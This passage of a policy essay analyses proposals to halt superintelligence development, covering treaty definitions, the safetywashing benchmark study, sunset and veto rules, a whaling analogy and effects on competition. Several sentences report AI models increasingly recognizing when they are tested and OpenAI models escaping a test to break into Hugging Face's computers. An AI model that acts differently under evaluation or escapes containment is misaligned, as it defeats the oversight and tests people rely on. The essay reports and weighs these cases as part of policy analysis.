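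President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025 was much broader. It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other "countries of concern", and suspended it in the United States until officials had written a new policy. The order covered work on any infectious agent or toxin if the work could have significant consequences for society and would "seek or achieve" one of seven outcomes, such as making a germ spread more easily. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. That July, the journal Science reported that NIH had suspended dozens of studies, including some on tuberculosis that critics thought posed little danger of starting a pandemic.

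Small differences in wording determine which scientists have to stop. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* described the 2014 pause as covering projects intended to make a virus more dangerous. The official definition instead covered projects that someone could reasonably expect to have that effect, even if their purpose was entirely different. The 2025 order also covers results that nobody wanted or expected. Article VIII of the MIRI draft is closest to the official 2014 definition, since it depends on what research "would" do, but it doesn't specify who should have been able to foresee this.

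The virologists mostly risked losing their grants. AI companies pay for their own research, so a halt would need a legal ban, and a scientist who misread the definition could face penalties much more serious than lost funding.

### Three difficult projects

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model's parameters produce its behaviour, partly to help people check whether the model is safe. Their discoveries can also make AI more efficient. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, described induction heads, small mechanisms in a model that find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy what followed it. Later that year, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used a test based on induction heads to help design H3, a partial replacement for the transformer that could generate text faster.

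Suppose an interpretability team working under the MIRI draft finds that its method cuts the cost of training tenfold. A rule based on intent would never cover the team's work, and a rule based on reasonable expectations would cover it only once someone could foresee the saving. A rule based on results would cover it from the day of the discovery. Under the draft, members are to set up secure ways to report and contain inadvertent discoveries, so the team would probably hand over its findings. Other safety researchers might then lose access to a good method of inspecting models. Officials would have to decide whether that loss was worse than the risk of cheaper training, which is a value judgment they couldn't make just by measuring the method.

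A drug company might train a model to reason about chemistry and find that the model also gets better at mathematics and programming. Article VIII protects the company only if its research doesn't advance general abilities, and it sets no threshold below which such gains can be ignored. The benefit to patients doesn't count under the article. The carve-outs for medicine lift the limits on training but don't clearly excuse restricted research.

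Scher has since suggested more exact criteria for keeping AI from becoming able to do AI research. For example, computer code could be limited to 5% of a model's training data, and the finished model could be required to score below a set level on tests of AI research. A chemistry model could plausibly meet both conditions. But Scher concedes that no test can yet establish the upper limit of a model's abilities, so officials would still have to decide whether a possible medicine is worth the risk of a step towards ASI.

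Some safety researchers want to study models more capable than today's. The draft would let them examine existing models and fine-tune them within the 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP cap, and officials could permit larger runs for safety evaluations. But the draft is meant to prevent anyone from training a much more capable model to see how it misbehaves. Scher and colleagues expect that much harder alignment problems will probably appear only in very advanced systems, when humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, researchers under a halt could not observe the problems they most need to solve, and observing them would be too dangerous anyway. A researcher who thinks a slightly stronger model could be contained safely would permit training one, also for the sake of safety.

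### Separating safety from capability

These projects are awkward partly because some safety techniques also make AI more capable. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, a paper from Oxford, lists this side effect among the risks of cooperation between rival states. A halt that exempted "safety research" would therefore need some way to identify which research qualifies.

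Benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, are an obvious candidate. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from general ability. They collected dozens of chat models' scores on common tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined these into a single capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of tests on which the models differ most. This score accounted for roughly three quarters of the variation between models. The researchers then calculated the correlation between the models' capability ranking and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

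Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. More capable models also did better on the Brier score, which depends on both accuracy and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right), but mostly not on a measure of calibration alone. They had worse safety scores on tests of dangerous knowledge, such as how to make weapons. Ren and colleagues call presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety "safetywashing".

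An agency that licensed any research that improved safety scores would therefore allow a lot of capability research. But the study compared finished models, not the projects that produced them, so it doesn't show that the two kinds of research are inseparable. A technique might make a model more truthful without making it more capable, even if more capable models are usually more truthful. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. Safety scores have become harder to trust since 2024 because, as Scher notes, models increasingly recognize when they are being tested.

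More recent efforts classify the computing power that companies use. According to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic disclosed that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety. Anthropic counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. This convention is sensible for a company that wants to avoid overstating its safety work, but under a halt it would make all of this mixed work illegal, while counting the work as safety would make it legal.

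In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose slowing AI development by shifting compute away from capability research. In their example, capability research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. They estimate that thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. Auditors would still need a definition of capability research, which Dean and Larsen propose, but a dispute over a project would matter less than under a ban, because a company that lost would not face prison sentences and could charge the project to its remaining allowance.

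### Who has to prove what

Article II of the MIRI draft presumes that unauthorized training beyond the limits is aimed at ASI, so officials don't have to prove what the developer wanted. Scher and colleagues have good reason for this presumption, since a company can easily hide its aims and might create ASI by accident. An honest developer could also avoid the presumption by asking for permission.

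Criminal law sometimes makes similar assumptions. In Singapore, a court presumes that anyone caught with more than 15 grams of cannabis is trafficking in it, but the accused can try to prove otherwise. Article II mentions no such opportunity. Read literally, the article also applies to minor offenders, because the rules on training include the list of approved techniques. A translation firm that used an unlisted method in a run of 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, costing perhaps $20,000, would count as trying to build something able to destroy humanity.

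Drafters could punish people just for exceeding the limits, as police fine speeding drivers without assuming that they meant to kill someone. The presumption matters more when a government is the suspect, since the draft allows sanctions and, as a last resort, military strikes. Iraq shows the danger of making a state prove its innocence. It destroyed many of its banned weapons in 1991 without keeping records that satisfied United Nations inspectors. The United States and its allies treated the gaps as signs of a hidden arsenal and invaded in 2003, but found no stockpiles. But a rule that required proof of intent could give a real ASI project time to finish. Weighing these two mistakes is again a question of inductive risk.

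The presumption doesn't cover research that involves no illegal training run. Inspectors would have to watch people to find such research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. The draft suggests that American and Chinese officials interview researchers who have worked on restricted topics or who work on closely related ones. Officials from a researcher's own government could sit in to prevent misconduct. The two countries could also place auditors in organizations whose legal work looks much like restricted research.

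Scher lists 28 ways of checking compliance or discouraging violations, including rewards for whistleblowers, monitoring software on work computers, lie detectors, sting operations and official review of papers before publication. He guesses that making the research illegal would cut effort on it to 1–10% of its earlier level, since most people and companies obey the law. He warns that governments could misuse some of these measures for political repression. A researcher who has lived under a police state might reasonably want much stronger evidence that ASI is near before accepting these measures.

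### When the researcher is an AI

The MIRI draft lets people keep using existing models because Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. A year later, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

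Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude either led or collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, but no part of it was fully autonomous. About 30,000 AI agents ran at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform. Claude's judgement also improved. At difficult points in a project, Claude matched researchers' choice of next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% the following April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

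METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, based on the company's internal data and interviews with its staff. METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that publishing exactly what drove the speedup would show others how to go faster, and that the details were commercially sensitive. In effect, Anthropic had imposed a small research restriction of its own, partly out of a concern that MIRI shares and partly to protect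 its business.

Anyone drafting a halt now has to decide whether using a model can count as developing AI. The MIRI draft already forbids doing banned research with an AI's help, but its inspectors look mainly for training, and an AI that thinks up new methods and writes the code to test them isn't itself being trained. Scher and colleagues predicted in 2025 that AI able to automate much of AI development would force officials to control how people run models as well as how they train them.

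One way to do this is to screen what people ask models to do and what the models produce. Many AI companies already screen for dangerous requests, and Scher thinks they could easily add AI research to the list. Proving to foreign inspectors that the screening covers everything would be much harder. Scher argues that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than closely monitoring people. That is true of agents working alone in a data centre, but people write many of the requests, which can include medical questions and business plans.

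Officials could instead let chips run only approved models. Nobody can reliably rule out that a model can do AI research, and Scher thinks this favors a list of permitted models over a list of forbidden ones. The developer would then have to show that a model was safe to use. Such a list might exclude the best programming assistants, because the skills that improve a payroll system also help improve a training run. It could also stop safety research that AI now helps with. At Anthropic, safety work used about 12% of the compute in research that AI itself carried out, twice its share across all the company's research.

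The Sanders–Casar bill goes further by banning systems that can automate AI research, whether or not anyone uses them for that. Officials then don't have to read people's requests, but both the biologist and the AI company lose access to the model.

None of these rules would reliably control models with published parameters. Anyone can run a copy on unmonitored chips, and Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't feasibly prevent people from using models that are already public. If a public model became good enough at AI research, inspectors could no longer find secret projects by tracking the few thousand people with the right skills.

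## When does a halt end, and who decides?

The longer a halt lasts, the more chances people have to find gaps in its rules, and the longer everyone goes without better AI. Its drafters therefore need a sunset condition, or a good reason for leaving one out. They can tie the end of the halt to a date, an institutional event, a technical finding or public consent.

If a halt ends too early, the catastrophe its supporters feared can still happen, and its victims would include people in countries that had no say in the decision. If it ends too late, it mainly hurts people whom better AI would have helped, such as patients with incurable diseases, and developers who could have built it safely. Drafting a halt to avoid one of these errors usually makes the other more likely.

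### Dates and institutions

The 2023 letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called for a pause of at least six months. Anyone can check a fixed end date, and no official can bend it, but it isn't tied to the danger. A pause starting in March 2023 would have reached six months in September, whatever researchers had learned by then, and someone would have had to decide whether "at least" meant longer. Companies could also have spent the time buying chips and collecting data, then begun a much larger training run as soon as the pause ended. Politicians and companies accept short pauses more readily than long ones, so if the danger is real, a fixed date will probably end the pause too early.

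The Sanders–Casar pause would instead last until the new department is fully staffed and has written its safety rules, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Advanced AI companies would also have to obtain a federal charter and let regulators inspect their premises, examine their models and question their employees, so they would have less freedom after the pause than before it. The American pause on gain-of-function research ended similarly in 2017, once the government had a procedure for reviewing risky proposals.

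A halt that ends this way could end too early or too late. A president who wanted faster AI could appoint a secretary who quickly wrote very weak rules, which would put everyone at risk. A president or Senate that neglected the department would prolong the pause and hurt developers and their customers. Such neglect happens. From January 2017 to March 2022, the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees who lose their jobs, had too few members to decide cases. Few agencies fill every post, so companies might also go to court over what "fully staffed" means.

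The bill's ban on ASI has no sunset condition. The sponsors call it permanent, although a later Congress could repeal it. Someone who fears only unsafe ASI would want the ban to last only until ASI is safe, and some of the bill's supporters may not want a permanent ban either. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future" in a statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times.

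### Scientific consensus and public consent

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The statement had more than 71,000 signatures by July 2026.

The words "will be done" in the first condition require more than a technical judgment, because scientists would have to agree both that a safe method exists and that companies and governments will use it. Someone would also have to decide how broad the consensus must be. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. With 38% holding that view, there is no consensus that ASI would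 be safe, but people could reasonably disagree about whether a share of 10% or 2% would be low enough. They could also disagree about whose opinion counts, since many of the best-informed scientists work for companies that would profit from lifting the ban.

A halt that lasts until scientists reach a consensus can make that consensus harder to reach, because researchers can't study the stronger models that might settle the matter. Such a halt therefore tends to end late. If the consensus were wrong, the halt would end too early, and the mistake might be irreversible.

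Requiring public buy-in has a moral advantage over leaving the decision to any panel of experts, because the people who would bear the risk get to accept or refuse it. This matters a great deal for a halt meant to be procedurally neutral. But a vote in one country can't show that people elsewhere accept a risk they would share, and a healthy majority could vote to extend a halt that delays treatments for a sick minority. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports that the organizers' polling found 64% agreement with the statement and 5% support for the status quo. That is good evidence that people support starting a prohibition, but it doesn't show what would persuade them to lift one.

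In a 2026 conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues present their treaty as an example of how the statement's prohibition could work in practice, but their draft omits the statement's conditions for lifting the prohibition. Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration, and no article sets a test for ending it. The accompanying paper suggests some conditions, including an established consensus that alignment methods work, but public consent isn't among them. The decision to end the halt would belong to two governments, one of which doesn't hold free national elections.

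### Conditions that go beyond safety

Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders might wait for a field of alignment research with a years-long record of success, agreement that its methods would work on ASI, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project to build ASI cautiously. They add that leaders may want to solve or mitigate unemployment, concentrated power and instability between states before lifting the restrictions.

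Each added condition makes a late ending more likely. If leaders adopted all seven, and each independently had a 90% chance of being met within thirty years, the chance of meeting all seven by then would be about 48%.

The last three conditions also change what the halt is for. A minimal halt is supposed to leave the distribution of wealth open, but a halt that continues until leaders have dealt with unemployment gives them a reason to settle the distribution first. People who would welcome a world with little paid work might not regard mass unemployment as a problem. The condition on concentrated power raises a different problem, because the two states with vetoes would judge whether too few people held too much power. Leaving these conditions out isn't neutral either. If the halt ended as soon as alignment was solved, a handful of people might control an obedient superintelligence, which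 is what people worried about a takeover want to prevent.

Sanders's earlier proposal for a moratorium on data centres, the U.S. Senate bill S. 4214, goes much further. Nobody could build or upgrade an AI data centre until Congress had passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, preventing job losses from AI and sharing AI companies' wealth with the American people. The laws would also have to ensure that new data centres created union jobs, didn't raise consumers' electricity bills or worsen climate change, and had the consent of nearby communities. The moratorium could therefore continue because of a dispute over unions, even if legislators were satisfied that AI was safe.

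A later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting these conditions, so their force is political. Companies want to build, and the moratorium would give them a reason to accept the rest of Sanders's programme. S. 4214 would also ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to countries without comparable laws, and that ban wouldn't expire with the moratorium. An ally could therefore lose access to American chips because its labour laws differed.

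### When the two governments disagree

Under the MIRI draft and both of Sanders's bills, the halt continues unless someone acts to end it. How much this matters depends on who must agree to the change.

Suppose the United States and China are the only members of a council that governs a halt, and each has a veto. The council's rules could keep the halt in place until both vote to lift it, or end it on a set date unless both vote to renew it.

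| United States wants to | China wants to | If lifting needs both votes | If renewal needs both votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Continue | Halt continues | Halt continues |
| Continue | End | Halt continues | Halt ends |
| End | Continue | Halt continues | Halt ends |
| End | End | Halt ends | Halt ends |

The rules differ only when the governments disagree. One government can then prolong the halt if lifting it requires both, or end it if renewing it requires both. Suppose the council votes every three years, and each government has an even chance of wanting to continue, independently of the other. A halt then has a 75% chance of surviving each vote if lifting requires both governments, and a 25% chance if renewal does. After three votes, the chances are about 42% and 2%. Real governments influence each other, which would narrow the gap. Adding members with vetoes would widen it.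 With five such members, the chances of surviving a single vote would be about 97% if lifting required all five and 3% if renewal did.

Governments can also use a veto to bargain. Under the first rule, a government that privately thought ASI had become safe could refuse to lift the halt until it got a trade deal. Under the second rule, a government could threaten to let the halt lapse, but the threat would be hard to believe if that government thought ASI would kill everyone.

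The MIRI draft uses the first rule for the agreement as a whole. Scher and colleagues see this as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the limits. All members could attend review conferences every three years and recommend amendments, but the council wouldn't have to adopt them. Members outside the council would never get the leverage that states without nuclear weapons had when the Non-Proliferation Treaty's initial 25-year term ended and the great powers needed their votes to extend it.

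For emergencies, the draft uses the second rule. If someone discovered a much cheaper way to train AI, the Director-General could cut the limit on training runs tenfold that day. The cut would lapse after thirty days unless the whole council approved it, so a government that wanted to keep the old limit would only have to withhold its approval. The draft therefore makes the halt hard to end openly but fairly easy to let weaken as methods improve.

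The thirty-day limit usefully stops one official from continuing to tighten the rules without anyone's consent. But if a deadlock lets the emergency change expire, it puts at risk everyone who would suffer if the new method led to ASI. If the change stayed in force instead, a mistaken alarm would hurt developers and their customers.

### Leaving the agreement

A government that can't get the halt lifted may leave under Article XV, on twelve months' notice, if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. During that year, it would have to send its chip clusters above the 16-H100 limit and its equipment for making advanced chips to places the council approves, or permanently disable them. After leaving, it could still face sanctions or even military strikes if there were credible evidence that it was working towards ASI.

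Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they could not readily find an earlier treaty with a withdrawal clause as far-reaching as the duty to give up chips on leaving. They point to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, despite the threat of sanctions. Without the duty to give up chips, a state could build large data centres under the agreement's protection, then withdraw and keep them.

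The duty applies to chips regardless of what their owner uses them for, so a country that left would also lose many of the computers that run AI for its hospitals and banks. If its voters elected a government that considered the danger exaggerated, that government would find it very expensive to leave. This seriously limits self-government, though anyone who expects ASI to kill people in every country will think the limit justified.

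The clause would be much harder to enforce against the United States or China, because no one could easily make a nuclear power ship its data centres abroad. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, such as letting American and Chinese officials install switches that could permanently shut down each other's chips. Without such a measure, the two countries would have a way out that other members lacked, in addition to their vetoes.

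### The whaling moratorium

In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission, which regulates whaling under a 1946 treaty, voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Many supporters argued that scientists knew too little about whale numbers to set safe quotas. The commission was to assess the effects by 1990 and consider new limits, but the moratorium is still in force.

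The voting rule helps explain why. Changing the catch limits takes a three-quarters majority, so slightly more than a quarter of the votes can keep them at zero. In 2018 members voted 41 to 27 against a Japanese plan to allow some commercial whaling again. Those 41 votes, about 60% of the total, would have been too few to renew the moratorium if renewal had required a three-quarters majority.

Members also disagreed about what the moratorium was for. Whaling countries pointed to the 1946 treaty, whose stated purpose is to conserve whales and so "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". In their view, the commission had stopped the hunt to collect better data and should resume it where whales were plentiful. Its scientific committee developed a cautious method for calculating quotas, but the commission would not use it, and the committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned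 in protest in 1993. Australia and other opponents of whaling had come to think commercial hunting should end for good, however many whales there were. The 1982 decision set a date for a review but no conditions under which the commission would have to allow whaling again, so neither side could prove the other wrong.

Several countries found ways around the moratorium. The treaty lets a member exempt itself from a decision by objecting in time. Norway did this and has hunted minke whales commercially since 1993. Japan also objected, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened to cut off its access to American fishing grounds. It then issued permits under a clause that allows killing whales for scientific research, and sold the meat. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that the permits for Japan's Antarctic programme were not for purposes of scientific research.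 Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

Indigenous communities in places such as Alaska and Greenland may hunt whales for subsistence under a separate exemption. For years Japan asked for quotas for its coastal towns, which also have a long whaling tradition, but never got them. Opposing members objected to the commercial sale of the meat, among other things. Which communities the moratorium restricted therefore depended partly on a judgement about which traditions deserved protection.

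The moratorium cut commercial whaling enormously, so supporters of open-ended halts can fairly count it as a success. But it also shows that people who vote for the same halt with different aims can later quarrel over ending it. Scher and colleagues end their plan with a stage called "Safe implementation of superintelligence", while Sanders wants a permanent ban. Supporters of the plan and supporters of the ban could work together for years, then quarrel as soon as alignment researchers succeeded. Whale populations can survive some hunting by Japan, but a country that left an AI halt could do far more harm, since humanity would not survive even one ASI if MIRI is right.

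### Open-ended halts and conditional pauses

The main argument for an open-ended halt is that nobody knows how long alignment research will take. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough. They prefer an agreement that allows for a halt lasting decades, because leaders could still end it early if they came to believe a shorter one was acceptable. If the halt had a fixed end date, those who wanted to extend it would have to win a new agreement just when companies were preparing to start again.

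Leaders can also lift a halt that has lasted too long, whereas nobody can reverse human extinction. How much this asymmetry matters depends on how likely extinction is and how long the halt lasts. The deaths of people waiting for a cure are irreversible too, and a halt that led to permanent stagnation would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. An open-ended halt may end sooner than its drafters hope. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a secret project building ASI against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves.

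A conditional pause would let development continue until tests showed that a system had reached an agreed level of danger, such as being able to copy itself to other computers and keep running without help. The developer would then have to stop until it could show that its safeguards worked. Advocates expect much broader support for this than for an immediate halt, since few people want to build a system that has just failed a safety test. Safety researchers would also have more capable models to study, and the pause would come when it was most useful.

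Scher and colleagues think the main danger of a conditional pause is that it might start only after someone had trained a catastrophically dangerous system. Models are also getting better at recognizing tests. If a test missed a dangerous ability, the pause would never begin, and a condition for ending it would be useless.

Someone also has to make the condition binding in advance. In July 2026, according to Scripps News, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Such an incident could well have triggered a conditional pause, but none was in force, and OpenAI released Astra in early September.

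Some company leaders attach a different condition, that their rivals stop too. According to the findings in U.S. Senate bill S. 4214, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries had also paused. Dario Amodei said that he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. A halt on these terms would protect a careful country from being overtaken, but it could collapse as soon as one participant cheated or another wrongly believed it had.

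## Does a halt favour the companies already ahead?

Hassabis and Amodei, who both say they would slow down if others did, run companies that a halt could protect. If a law stopped everyone from training better models, theirs would stay among the best while the law lasted, and no start-up could overtake them. Critics therefore suspect that some leaders who warn about AI really want protection from competitors. But the same law would stop those leaders from building the products their investors are counting on, so it isn't clear that they would benefit overall.

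### How a costly rule can pay

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains one reason companies sometimes want regulation. In its model, a dominant firm with small competitors does something that raises everyone's costs, such as lobbying for a strict product standard. If each extra unit now costs the small firms more to make, they make fewer, and the market price goes up. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost.

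Suppose a safety rule adds $3 to the small firms' cost per sale and $1 to the dominant firm's. If customers can't do without the product, the price goes up by about $3 and the dominant firm makes about $2 more on each sale. If customers would switch to something else if the price rose by more than 50 cents, the dominant firm makes 50 cents less on each sale and would have been better off without the rule.

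Salop and Scheffman thought this strategy more credible than predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive competitors out, because profits rise immediately and the competitors don't have to go bankrupt. One of their examples came from Pennington, an antitrust case about American coal mining. According to the economist Oliver Williamson, an industry-wide wage agreement raised costs more for small firms, which relied on labour, than for large ones, which relied on machines.

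Much of the cost of complying with AI rules would be fixed, because a company needs lawyers, auditors and secure premises however many customers it has. A bill of $20 million a year is 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, and 40% for one that takes in $50 million. Unlike the costs in the wage example, a fixed cost doesn't make an extra sale more expensive, so it mainly helps a dominant firm by driving small firms out or discouraging new ones from starting. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs.

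Companies that want such rules often find allies with better motives. The economist Bruce Yandle named this pattern in 1983 in *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Baptists campaign for laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support the same laws because they can then sell to Sunday drinkers. Yandle had reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s, and was surprised to find that some industry representatives feared he would get rid of costly rules. A compute cap is the kind of rule he noticed regulators like, one that is simple and treats everyone identically, because such rules are easy to enforce and have "a false ring of fairness".

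In a campaign for a halt, people who fear extinction correspond to the Baptists. The bootleggers could be the leading AI companies, or a company that has fallen behind and needs time to catch up. Yandle's theory helps explain how a law passes, but it can't be used to judge whether the law is good, because bootleggers' profits are not evidence that the Baptists are wrong about alcohol.

### A thousandfold gap

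The MIRI draft exempts existing models from its limits, but anyone who started later would have to stay within them. Suppose an incumbent sells a model trained with 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. That figure is an assumption, because the leading developers seldom publish their compute. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

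Under the draft, the incumbent could improve its model with up to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of post-training. A newcomer could use 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for pre-training and the same 10<sup>23</sup> for post-training, so its model would be trained with about a thousandth of the compute used for the incumbent's.

Better methods would normally close this gap. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, the newcomer matches the incumbent's old model in about 6.3 years (log 1,000 ÷ log 3). If the old model took only 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the wait is about 4.2 years. At the 60-fold yearly rate that MIRI's team has suggested, even the thousandfold gap would close in about 20 months. But the draft restricts the research that produces better methods. The more effective these restrictions are, the longer the incumbent stays ahead, and if they worked perfectly, the newcomer would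 never catch up by training its own model.

The newcomer doesn't have to start from nothing, though. Scher and colleagues expect many large models to have published parameters, and anyone could post-train one within the same 10<sup>23</sup> cap as the incumbent. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, for example, took about five times as much compute as the draft would allow for a new model. The incumbent's practical advantage is its lead over the best published model, which is probably much smaller than the thousandfold gap suggests. A newcomer could also narrow that lead by distilling the incumbent's model. But leading companies' terms of service generally forbid customers from using a model's answers to build a competitor, and a halt would make those terms much more valuable.

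Owners of computing hardware would get some protection too. Any cap on chip production would leave room only for replacements and a modest expansion, and owners of small clusters might have to move them into larger data centres, which could stay privately owned. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google would own scarcer hardware and gain tenants. Since AI chips typically last only a few years, this advantage would depend on who got the replacements, which the draft doesn't settle.

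Incumbents would also lose a great deal. Anthropic recently sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a critical commentary from a conservative site. People who bought at that price presumably expected much better models. And if four or five companies sold similar models that none of them could improve much, they would have to compete mainly on price. So a halt on MIRI's terms could protect incumbents from newcomers but leave them much poorer than an open race would. Whether it favours them depends on whether they are compared with newcomers or with how they would do in an open race.

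Scher and colleagues support grandfathering because they judged the models of 2025 useful and not catastrophically dangerous, a reason unrelated to protecting companies. That reason is weaker if today's models are more dangerous.

### Changing the design

The advantage to incumbents comes from combining a low cap on new models with permission to keep old ones. The table compares what each side could legally offer under four rules, still assuming that the leader already has a model trained with 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

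| Rule | Leader's largest model | Newcomer's largest new model | Who gains ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> | Incumbents |
| The same cap, with larger old models withdrawn | 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> | Newcomers |
| Ban only above 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>27</sup> | Rich companies that are behind |
| Pause, then licences | Whatever officials approve | Whatever officials approve | Large companies |

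A cap at the frontier stops the leader and lets everyone else continue, but it would do little for most start-ups. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP costs around a million dollars, so at the same price per operation a run of 10<sup>27</sup> would cost around a billion. The main beneficiaries would be wealthy companies in third or fourth place. The 2023 letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* proposed such a cap, asking labs to stop training systems only if they were more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI would have had to stop, while its competitors could have spent six months catching up. Musk signed the letter in the same month that he incorporated xAI. He had warned about AI for years and may well have been sincere, but the pause would still have helped his company.

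This design is fairer to companies that are behind but probably less safe, because it lets many more developers reach the most dangerous level anyone has reached so far. A drafter who thinks current models are already nearly too dangerous would be accepting extra risk to preserve competition.

Withdrawing old models hurts the leading companies most. Miotti's treaty would require this, because it bans even the use of systems above its limit. The leaders would still have their staff, customers and data, but they would have to compete with models that a newcomer could match for about a million dollars. Hospitals, small businesses and other customers that had built services on the withdrawn models would lose too. Officials also couldn't recall every copy of a published model, so people who ignored the law would have better AI than everyone else.

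The Sanders–Casar bill would at first hurt the leading companies if, as Schlangen argues, their current models have banned traits. That effect might reverse once the pause ended and licensing began, because OpenAI or Google could easily pay for the charter, approvals and inspections, whereas a company with 30 employees might give up. Sanders and Casar want to restrain "AI oligarchs", but the new department could shield them from smaller competitors unless it kept its procedures cheap.

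An open race may favour incumbents as well. If AI speeds up AI research, the companies with the best models can improve them fastest, and each new generation costs more to match. But newcomers can still catch up in a race. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, when OpenAI already had GPT-3, and Anthropic now has some of the best models in the world. Under a halt like the one MIRI proposes, a similar group would have to use a small new model or somebody else's old one.

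### Evidence from privacy and pollution rules

No government has halted AI training, so the best evidence about competition comes from other rules. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforced since May 2018, restricts how organizations use personal data. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology vendors used by more than 27,000 leading websites, such as advertising and analytics companies. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of these vendors for visitors from the EU fell by 15%.

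Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones. In a 2020 version of the study, Johnson and colleagues found that this raised the relative concentration of the vendor market by 17%. Most of the increase came from vendors that use personal data. The changes in the overall market faded by the end of 2018, but they lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely.

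In *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger sample of more than 110,000 websites, which they followed for 18 months. Concentration among technology vendors rose, with most firms losing market share while Google gained. Even websites that catered to audiences outside the EU and weren't bound by the law reduced their connections to vendors.

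These studies are fairly strong evidence that an expensive and uncertain rule can help the largest firms even when it formally treats everyone alike. They bear mainly on licensing after a pause, and much less on a cap on training, which doesn't work by making each company prove that it meets a complicated standard. Greater concentration also doesn't mean that the GDPR failed, since the law's supporters wanted fewer companies to handle people's data, and for a time fewer did.

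Regulation can burden large firms more than small ones, as pollution rules show. In *Do Environmental Regulations Disproportionately Affect Small Businesses?* (2013), Randy Becker, Carl Pasurka and Ronald Shadbegian found that larger American factories spent more on running pollution controls, relative to their output, than smaller ones. Laws often exempt small plants, and inspectors may concentrate on big ones. Regulators can therefore offset large firms' advantage in handling paperwork, if legislators allow it.

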